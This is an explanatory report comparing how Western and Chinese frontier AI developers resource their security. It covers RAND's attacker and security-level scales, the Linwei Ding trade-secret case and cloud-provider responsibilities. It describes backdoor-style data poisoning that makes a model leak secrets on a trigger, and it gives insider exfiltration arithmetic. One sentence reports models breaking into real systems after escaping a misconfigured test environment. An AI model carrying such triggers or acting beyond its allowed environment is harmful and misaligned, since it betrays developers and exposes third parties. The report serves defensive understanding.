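# Differences in security resourcing between Western and Chinese frontier AI developers

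## What does an AI developer have to protect, and how is its protection measured?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They have to protect things that others would like to steal or tamper with, above all the trained models. A developer's security resourcing is the staff, money, tools and infrastructure it uses for this protection. Some of these resources are its own, and some come from a parent company or a supplier. Security resourcing varies a great deal between developers, and size and ownership probably explain as much of the variation as nationality does.

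### The developers and their owners

Five Western companies matter here. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which is part of the listed group Alphabet. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a commercial company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft is another large shareholder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter sets a public purpose alongside profit. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Elon Musk founded xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which has been listed since June 2026. Meta,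 the owner of Facebook, is a listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

The eight Chinese developers are more varied. Alibaba and Tencent are listed technology groups with large cloud businesses. ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok, is privately held. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, formally belongs to its employees, who hold their stakes through a trade union. The other four are far younger and smaller. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of. Moonshot AI is a startup funded by venture investors and Alibaba. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

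### What there is to steal or damage

An AI developer's most valuable single asset is usually its model weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, researchers who have worked on protecting weights, describe them in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as "a very, very long series of numbers" that holds everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement, restrictions or monitoring.

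The thief also avoids the cost of training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, leading models of the time, cost a reported $78 million and nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but might infer it from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

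Algorithmic insights are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, held in code, documents and people's heads. A thief who steals weights gets one finished model, whereas stolen insights can help him build better models for years, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before it was published could have made every later model of its own more usable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Some insights are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call, which makes them harder to guard than a weights file of several terabytes.

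Much of a developer's training data is a weak target for theft because the developer scraped it from the public web or bought it from brokers who also sell to others. The data worth stealing is whatever nobody else has, such as work commissioned from experts or a collection that took years to clean.

User data consists of conversations, uploaded files, and account and payment details. A breach harms customers first. A thief can use the data for fraud or blackmail, or to spy on the companies and public bodies whose staff paste their work into a chatbot. Data can also leak without being stolen. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

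A developer also has to protect its model's integrity, meaning that the model is still the one it meant to build. A saboteur can do damage without stealing anything, by altering the weights or slipping poisoned examples into the training data so that the model gives wrong or dangerous answers. The change may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a variant of this attack in which poisoned data causes a deployed model to reveal its developer's secrets when triggered.

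### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The usual scale for measuring how well a developer protects its model weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and built the scale in four steps.

They began by sorting attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which set an upper bound for a single operation:

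| Operational capacity | Team | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but legitimate access |
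| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that such a state considers most important.

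The second step was a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around the access control system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

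The vectors range from mundane ones, such as outdated software, to rare ones, such as a military takeover of the data centre. The AI-specific group includes distillation, which copies part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs, without taking the original's weights. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors in the real world.

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic defences. By these scores, eight of the 38 vectors were likely beyond OC1 to OC3 attackers but within reach of state operations, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

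The last step produced the security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each level can probably stop attackers in the category with the same number, and RAND lists the minimum measures it would need. RAND places each measure at the lowest level where the matching attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary office security, and SL2 is current good practice applied without gaps. SL3 adds defences against the company's own staff. At SL4, the weights sit in isolated setups behind four independent layers of defence. SL5 has eight layers and a network with almost no link to the outside.

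The lower half of the scale is much better supported than the upper half. RAND writes that SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, but that one could only plausibly claim this for SL5. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible for the time being and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed sharply about the higher levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would hold against anyone and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

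### One attack, level by level

An attacker who wants to copy a model's weights might steal an employee's login. He could send the employee a link to a fake sign-in page, collect the password and one-time code, and pass both to the real site within seconds.

SL1 does not reliably stop this. It requires a second factor at login but accepts a code from a text message or an app, and RAND cites a criminal service that gets past such codes for $400 a month. SL2 requires hardware security keys for anyone who touches the weights. These keys check the site's address before responding, so the fake page collects nothing reusable. SL2 also bars weights from laptops and limits access to the internal network.

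SL2 does not cover theft by employees with legitimate access, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses this risk mainly by preventing employees from reading the weights directly. They work through restricted interfaces, and making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

One interface RAND suggests lets researchers run any code but limits how much data they can take out, for example to one gigabyte per person per month, with at most 50 users. A single insider would then need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model. But if the model stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could keep only 4 bits per weight and still have a decent model. That cuts the time to about 21 years, and someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only five months. RAND advises developers to set their limits as if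 the model were at least ten times smaller.

A state could recruit the insider and also use zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. With enough of them, it could disable a cap that exists only in software, so SL4 builds the cap into hardware. SL2 should therefore stop the outside phisher and SL3 the dishonest employee, but stopping a determined state takes at least SL4.

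### What the scale leaves out

RAND wrote its framework for closed weights, which the developer keeps on servers while customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI cited control over its weights and source code as a reason for this approach in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Once anyone can download a model's weights, there is no point in guarding particular copies. Meta and most of the Chinese developers have published many of their models, so their security levels apply only to models they keep unreleased and to other models in the weeks or months before release.

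Even for a closed model, RAND's security level covers only the theft of weights. It does not cover training data, source code or the integrity of the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, and they point out that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A single rating of a developer's security would hide this difference.

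### Resources, controls and outcomes

Discussions of a company's security often conflate its resources, controls and outcomes. Resources are what the company puts in, such as staff and money. Controls are the measures in operation, such as hardware keys on every sensitive login. Outcomes are the attacks that fail. Resources don't guarantee protection, since a developer can employ hundreds of security engineers and still have a copy of its weights on a forgotten server.

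RAND's security levels combine outcomes, controls and resources. RAND defines SL3 by an outcome, that the system likely thwarts crime syndicates and insiders. Most of the items listed under SL3 are controls, but one is a resource, a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. A company of 5,000 would need 250 security staff. A startup of 200 would need 24, or 12 percent of its staff, so the requirement takes up the largest share of staff at the smallest developers.

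Outsiders can sometimes learn about a developer's resources. Controls are harder to assess, because a published policy doesn't show whether the developer follows it. A separate RAND study of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care treats requirements, verification and enforcement as distinct elements, each critical to compliance. Outcomes are the hardest to assess. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and SecurityWeek points out that thieves could take and misuse weights without anyone knowing. According to RAND, most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. The public record therefore can't show whether a developer that has never reported a theft has excellent defences or poor detection.

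Money helps, particularly from SL3 upward, where costs climb steeply, but extra spending often adds little protection because an attacker needs only one open route. Heavy spending to defend against software flaws, for example, does not stop a bribed engineer. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, broke into well-funded companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Okta, using targeted phishing and hijacked phone numbers.

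Improving security takes more than money. Popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings requires full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids, so reaching SL3 means changing how researchers work. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Other measures take years to build, and in 2024 some of those needed for SL5 did not exist as products, so even Alphabet could not have bought that level of security.

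At the bottom of the scale, a little money buys a lot of protection. A small company that rents servers from a standard cloud provider gets guarded data centres as part of the service, which is all that SL2 requires for their physical security. RAND advises companies at this stage against building their own security tools, because they are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

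None of the thirteen developers publishes a full security budget or headcount, partly out of caution. A detailed breakdown would show an attacker where the defence is thin, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share. American rules require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk and to report material incidents, but not to disclose how much they spend or how many people they employ on it.

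Even a company that wanted to publish its security resources would have trouble adding them up. Engineers who write access controls may count as infrastructure staff. Google's security teams protect the whole company, not just its AI work, and a developer that rents cloud computing pays for guards and encryption as part of its computing bill. Honest totals from two developers therefore might not be comparable.

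## What does Google DeepMind gain from Google's security organisation?

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so it can rely on Google's login system, data centres and chips, and on the teams that guard them. Few startups could afford a comparable security operation. It is hard to establish how much this protects Google DeepMind's AI work, because the same teams also look after Google's search engine, email service, phone operating system and cloud business. The best public evidence on whether they stop a dishonest employee comes from a criminal trial, and it is unfavourable to Google.

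### What Google has

Much of Google's present security system goes back to 2009, when intruders broke into its corporate network in an operation now known as Aurora. Google responded by redesigning staff access to depend on the user's identity and device, with no extra trust for connecting from inside the office.

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, lists Google's security controls. Google identifies every device before letting it onto the corporate network and requires every employee to use a second factor to log in. It logs file transfers, including those to outside storage services. It also keeps a database of badge swipes, login addresses and authentication records, which software and human analysts search for signs of trouble. Employees who travel to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran, automatically lose some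 network access. Only staff whose jobs require it can open the most sensitive files. Prosecutors had a reason to make this list long, since information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.

Google also controls much of its hardware. It designs its own AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs), and its servers carry a small security chip called Titan. When a server starts up, Titan checks whether anyone has altered the server's basic software. Engineers call such a chip a hardware root of trust, because every later check depends on it. Control of the hardware matters most from SL4 upward, where limits on outgoing data have to be built into the hardware. A company that designs its own servers could add these limits itself, whereas a tenant in someone else's data centre would have to persuade the owner to add them.

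Other teams study attackers. Project Zero looks for zero-days in widely used software, whoever makes it, and the Threat Intelligence Group tracks state-backed and criminal hackers. Google has also bought Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other organisations, and Wiz, which makes software that finds weaknesses in cloud systems. DeepMind can benefit when one of these teams learns of a new method of attack, but most of their work isn't done for DeepMind.

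According to the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks from its models, the company protects those models with "Google's common security infrastructure", which Google tests with staged attacks and improves based on the results. DeepMind also applies Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of six principles for securing AI systems. One is to use the same controls across the whole platform, so each AI team does not have to develop its own.

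### How much of it counts

A rough way to estimate what a division gets from its parent is:

effective resources = dedicated staff + (share of the parent's platform that covers AI work × size of that platform)

The platform is all the security work Google does outside DeepMind, measured here in staff. The share of that work that benefits DeepMind is hard to estimate because it varies so much between teams. Engineers who develop a server's start-up chip protect AI servers as fully as any others, and protecting one server doesn't reduce the protection of another, so nearly all of their work counts. But an analyst working on advertising fraud can't spend that time protecting DeepMind.

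Suppose a division has 60 security staff of its own and a parent with 2,600 more. All the numbers here are invented.

| Parent's team | Staff | Share covering AI work | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and data centres | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| Detection and response inside the company | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Security of consumer products | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Work for outside customers | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
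| Total | 2,600 | about 13% | 336 |

The division's effective resources are 60 + 336, or 396. An independent developer with no parent and 250 security staff, all working on AI, would have 250. The division's lead is therefore about 1.6 to one under the formula, whereas adding up headcounts would make it more than ten to one.

Even that lead would disappear if the hardware team's work covered only 30 percent of what the AI division needs, perhaps because the newest AI machines lacked some of the team's protections. The team's contribution would drop from 270 to 90, and the division's total would be 216, behind the independent developer. So the ranking can depend on a share that no outsider can observe, and the size of Google's whole security organisation is a poor measure of DeepMind's security resources.

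### What size costs

The formula includes the number of defenders but leaves out how much they have to defend. A large company has more people with legitimate access, and not all of them work in the AI division. Ding was a mid-level engineer working on Google's data centres, but his job gave him access to information about the chips and software on which Google trains its models. Even perfect vetting of DeepMind's own researchers would not have removed that risk.

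Being part of Google also gives attackers more to target. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI developers can have up to billions of lines of code, which makes their software hard to secure. Google also rents computing power to outside companies, including Anthropic, so it has to keep its customers' work separate from its own. DeepMind shares systems with the rest of Google, so a flaw in the company-wide login system, for example, would expose DeepMind even if it had made no mistake itself.

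The AI division also competes with Google's other products for the security team's attention. If criminals are breaking into customers' phones through a flaw in Google's software, the victims complain and the flaw needs fixing that day, whereas the theft of model weights may produce no complaints. Nevo argues that AI companies generally underinvest in security because they bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, a foreign state could plant a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, and the developer's profits would be unaffected until then. He also argues that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind. A rich company can afford the spending more easily, but it still has both incentives to underinvest.

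### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run AI work efficiently. For about a year from May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. The files covered Google's TPUs, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they also covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. The charges concerned technology for training models and did not include model weights.

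Estimates of the amount vary because the investigation grew. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice raised this to more than 1,000 when it added charges in February 2025. The Wire China's account of the trial puts the total at more than 14,000 pages. The government said 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google had software to detect confidential material leaving its network. A member of its security team explained in court that the software relied partly on labels, such as the author's identifier and the folder a document came from, and that copying and pasting removed them.

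Google's witnesses also described how much data Google had to search. Each day, one system recorded about 3 trillion data points of employee activity, and another recorded 6 million uploads and downloads. At that rate, if each of Ding's files counted as one event, his year of uploads made up roughly one in two million events. A filter that flagged only one in 10,000 harmless events would still raise 600 false alarms a day. This is a fair excuse for missing a single file, but a weaker one for missing the 129 files that Ding converted and uploaded to a personal account on 21 May 2022.

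Meanwhile, in June 2022, a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. From late October that year he spent almost five months in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November he pitched it to investors in Beijing while still employed by Google. In one document, the company proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for China.

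Google's security team missed Ding's earlier uploads but noticed when he uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the team suspected that he was planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. He denied that he was leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Google's logs already contained a record of the earlier uploads, but investigators did not find it until three weeks later.

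The badge system failed as well. While Ding was in China, his intern had his badge and swiped it now and then, at his request, so that he would seem to be in the office. His laptop's IP address could have shown where he was. The indictment gives almost exactly this mismatch between badge and login locations as an example of what would trigger an alert at Google. According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that it was not unusual for staff to swipe in for colleagues after Google began requiring them to return to the office. If so, the attendance rule made badge records less useful for security.

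Around 29 December, an outside tip about Ding's presentation in Beijing led Google to investigate him. Security staff suspended his access within an hour, locked his laptop remotely the next morning and searched his past network activity, which revealed the year of uploads. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

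In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, in this case China's, or knowledge that the theft would do so, and Chhabria found too little evidence of either, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned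 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The harm may have been limited. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the secrets to anyone or opened the files after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from the files. But Ding downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning, and without the tip he would probably have taken them to China.

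Despite its size, Google did badly at stopping an insider in this case. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft, but according to the trial evidence its systems caught only the last small batch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". Ding was not a formidable opponent either. He advertised on a stage in Beijing, which a trained spy would not have done, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's finding that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

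The size of Google's security organisation helped it investigate Ding quickly and thoroughly once it knew to look at him, but didn't stop him from taking material in the first place. A company without such detailed logs might never have learned what he took, and a slower one would have let him board his flight.

The case doesn't establish how well DeepMind guards its weights. The thefts took place in 2022 and 2023, outside DeepMind, and Google may have fixed the weaknesses since. Access to documents is also harder to restrict than access to weights, because engineers have to read documents for their work, while very few people need to copy a whole model. A theft that Google quietly stopped would probably never have reached a courtroom, so one public failure isn't enough to estimate how often Google's security fails.

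### What Google DeepMind promises

In its framework, DeepMind sets out how well it thinks models should be protected once they become dangerous. The first version, from May 2024, had no recommendations based on RAND's security levels. Version 2.0 added them in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Nevo criticised these recommendations, pointing out that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders.

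His criticism is now partly out of date. Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduces a "Security Level 2+", which starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. The framework recommends the following levels:

| What the model can do | Level | DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
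| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ | States may want it, but defences can adapt, and higher security would slow innovation |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI development substantially | 3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, though the weights alone are only part of the system |
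| Replace any team of AI researchers at Google for about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models |

The reasoning on weapons has a gap because it assumes that the person who steals the weights is also the person who uses them. A capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, so people with few resources could get them without stealing anything. DeepMind accepts that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, which is hard to reconcile with setting the security level by what the eventual users could steal for themselves.

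It is also unclear how much the plus sign adds. DeepMind says the extra measures "may include" background checks, insider-risk teams, round-the-clock incident response and staged attacks that imitate skilled hackers. These are mostly ways to vet and watch employees. Level 3 is the first to include measures that stop one person from accessing the weights alone. Ding's case suggests that this difference matters, because his employer already watched its staff closely and did not stop him.

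The levels are looser than they look in two other ways. DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures, so promising level 3 does not commit it to RAND's minimum security team or approval rules. A model can also go ahead without the recommended level if DeepMind judges its security adequate for another reason. One example it gives is security that matches what other developers apply to similar models, a standard that drops if those developers protect their models poorly.

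DeepMind openly acknowledges the competitive problem. It says its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them, and that SL4 in particular "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Nevo's point about rivals who don't spend on security applies even to a company with Alphabet's money.

DeepMind's actual security may be higher than 2+. The recommendations are minimums, and DeepMind says its protection may commonly exceed them. It also uses controls that Google built for the whole company, which apply regardless of a model's capabilities. Its promises are therefore a poor guide to its resources, but they show which attackers it has publicly undertaken to stop. For a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, those attackers don't include the intelligence services of leading states.

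Outsiders also have little means of checking. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the new version an improvement but finds its governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on general safety, gives DeepMind a C. It calls for an independent audit and says it remains unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without executive leadership, which would matter if a security team found a serious weakness shortly before a launch.

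### Meta

Meta is the other Western developer whose AI work sits inside a much larger consumer technology business. Its AI researchers can draw on security staff and data centres that also serve Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, though the same caution about headcounts applies. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta a D+, up from a D six months earlier, and notes that Meta's bug bounty now covers catastrophic risks. But few of the institute's 37 indicators concern security, so the gap between Meta's grade and DeepMind's doesn't show which of them guards its models better.

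Meta has at least separated its most sensitive AI work from the rest of the company. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a Financial Times report published in November and cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Meta has tens of thousands of employees with no need to be near the lab, and these restrictions suggest that it takes that risk seriously.

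A closed building is most useful for protecting algorithmic insights, since it keeps outsiders away from whiteboards and conversations. It would do much less against a theft like Ding's, because he had permission to see what he took, and he sent it out over the network from his work laptop.

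## How much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security comes from cloud providers?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, which secure the buildings and the machines. They have no parent company like Google to share its guards, chips and login system. The labs still have to decide who can log in, check the code they run and vet the people they hire. Cloud providers therefore do a lot to protect them against an intruder at the data centre, but very little against a stolen password or a dishonest researcher.

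### The providers in late 2026

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI had also signed contracts with Oracle, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

Anthropic's providers are easier to list because it had to publish a prospectus before its shares began trading in November 2026. The minimum payments it has guaranteed are $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity. In May 2026 it also began renting from SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for part of two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. That comes to roughly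 $45 billion, though either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. At the time, SpaceX was training xAI's next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't list all of its computing partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the partners' own filings. Amazon, SpaceX, the chip designer Broadcom and the data-centre company Nscale appear in both. Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which runs a large network of servers, appears only in Akamai's filings. Computing contracts also don't show whether any model weights are stored on the provider's machines.

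Several of Anthropic's cloud providers have a financial interest in protecting its models. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's investors, and they would lose money if a theft damaged the company. Two providers, Google and SpaceX, also develop competing models, so Anthropic has to trust them to keep their staff away from its work.

### Who guards each layer

Cloud providers call the division of work "shared responsibility". The provider secures the cloud itself, and the customer secures whatever it puts there. Where the line falls depends on what the customer rents:

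| Layer | Ordinary cloud service | Bare metal (a whole machine) | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Hardware | Provider | Mostly provider | Developer |
| Virtualisation | Provider | Developer, if it uses any | Developer |
| Identity | Provider runs the login service, developer sets the permissions | Mostly developer | Developer |
| Code | Developer | Developer | Developer |
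| Staff | Each company vets its own | Each company vets its own | Developer |

Microsoft provides the guards, cameras, locked cages and entry records at the Azure data centres OpenAI uses, and Amazon and Google do the same for Anthropic. Sometimes physical security depends on a company other than the cloud provider. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle supplies the computing, but a developer called Crusoe built the data centre, so OpenAI depends on Crusoe's physical security.

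The provider also buys or designs the servers, updates their basic software and destroys failed drives. Anthropic runs much of its work on chips that Amazon and Google design, so it benefits from the same hardware engineering that protects those companies' own AI. But it also has to trust the providers on many things it can't easily check. For example, a tenant can't easily open a server in the provider's data center to look for a device that an intruder has planted.

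Virtualisation software divides one physical machine between several customers. A flaw in it could let one customer read another's memory, and an administrator who controls the software might also be able to read customers' memory. Amazon says it designed its system so that its staff cannot log in to the machines that run customers' work. Confidential computing goes further by keeping data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's security plans, shows that in February 2026 the company listed a study of using confidential computing throughout its research as a possible "moonshot" security project. By April it had chosen two other projects.

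A customer can avoid sharing machines by renting them as bare metal, without the provider's virtualisation layer, but it then has to secure the low-level software itself. Anthropic (2026) added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres to its public roadmap in October 2026, explaining that both matter more as its bare-metal use and its own data centres grow. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports the plan for those data centres, citing the prospectus. Anthropic will gain control over layers it now rents, but it will have to learn to guard buildings, which Amazon and Google have done for about two decades.

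In June 2024, OpenAI said that its research systems ran on Azure and that it had built its identity system on Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. OpenAI added its own software to grant staff temporary access to sensitive systems. OpenAI therefore decides who may access model weights, but relies on Microsoft's software to verify their identity.

The lab is responsible for almost all of the top two layers. If its engineers write a program with a security flaw, the cloud will still run it. The provider vets its own technicians but has no say in whom OpenAI or Anthropic hires.

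### What the provider can't control

A cloud provider enforces the permissions its customer sets, even unwise ones. If a researcher has permission to copy a model and copies it for a foreign government, the copying looks authorised to the provider. So does access by a thief with a working password or API key, unless the customer has set extra rules about where and how people can use it.

Contractors make the problem larger. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models worked for outside vendors, and only the vendors vetted them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's account of the company's report. In April 2026, some contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to a restricted model, Mythos Preview, though they did not reach its weights. Amazon and Google could not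 have prevented this with better data-centre security.

Outside testers need access too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests after reaching the internet through a misconfigured environment at a third party (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The lab also controls its own release process. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A cloud provider can't tell which files a customer means to keep secret.

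### What each extra provider adds

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so every place that holds a copy has to be secure. In 2024, RAND advised keeping all copies on a small number of closely watched systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have since spread copies across more systems, because no single provider can supply enough chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab keeps its weights with four cloud providers, each with an independent 2 percent chance per year of an intrusion that reaches the weights. The lab's yearly risk is then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. A fifth provider of the same quality would raise it to about 10 percent, but one with a 10 percent chance of such an intrusion would raise it to about 17 percent, because that provider alone is a greater risk than the other four combined.

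The chances of theft at each provider aren't independent. Providers use some of the same software, and a thief who controls a senior administrator's account at the lab might reach the copies of the weights at every provider. These overlaps make the simple sum too high, because it counts the same break-in several times. But the sum also leaves out a new risk, that an attacker could misuse the tools the lab has to build to copy weights between clouds.

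According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects security to get harder, partly because new computing capacity is arriving from providers of "uneven security maturity". Anthropic doesn't say which providers it considers less mature. Another reason it gives is that thieves may want the weights more as it closes off other ways of copying its models.

Where a model runs also affects how much of its use the lab can monitor. As of February 2026, customers could use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services or directly from Anthropic. A version for national security work ran in two classified Amazon clouds, for the US government's Secret and Top Secret material. All its users needed security clearances, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did. Those data centres may well be the best guarded of the places that hold Claude's weights, but Anthropic has to rely almost entirely on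 other organisations to notice misuse there.

### The stolen Microsoft key

A cloud provider's mistake can expose customers who have done nothing wrong, as an intrusion at Microsoft showed in 2023. A group that Microsoft believes operates from China had obtained one of the secret keys Microsoft uses to sign login tokens. Microsoft's services accept a token with a valid signature as proof that a user has logged in, so the group could forge tokens for other people without their passwords or second factors. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, but because of a flaw in its checks, the forged tokens also opened business and government mailboxes.

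The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department and also read the mail of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The State Department discovered the intrusion using an alert its analysts had written and a detailed log that Microsoft then provided only to customers on a more expensive plan. The department relied on Microsoft to keep the key safe, and Microsoft learned of the problem from the department.

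The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. Despite its size, Microsoft had failed to retire an old key, and it never established how the group got it. The company later said that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on a programme to improve its security, which is more people than most AI developers employ in total.

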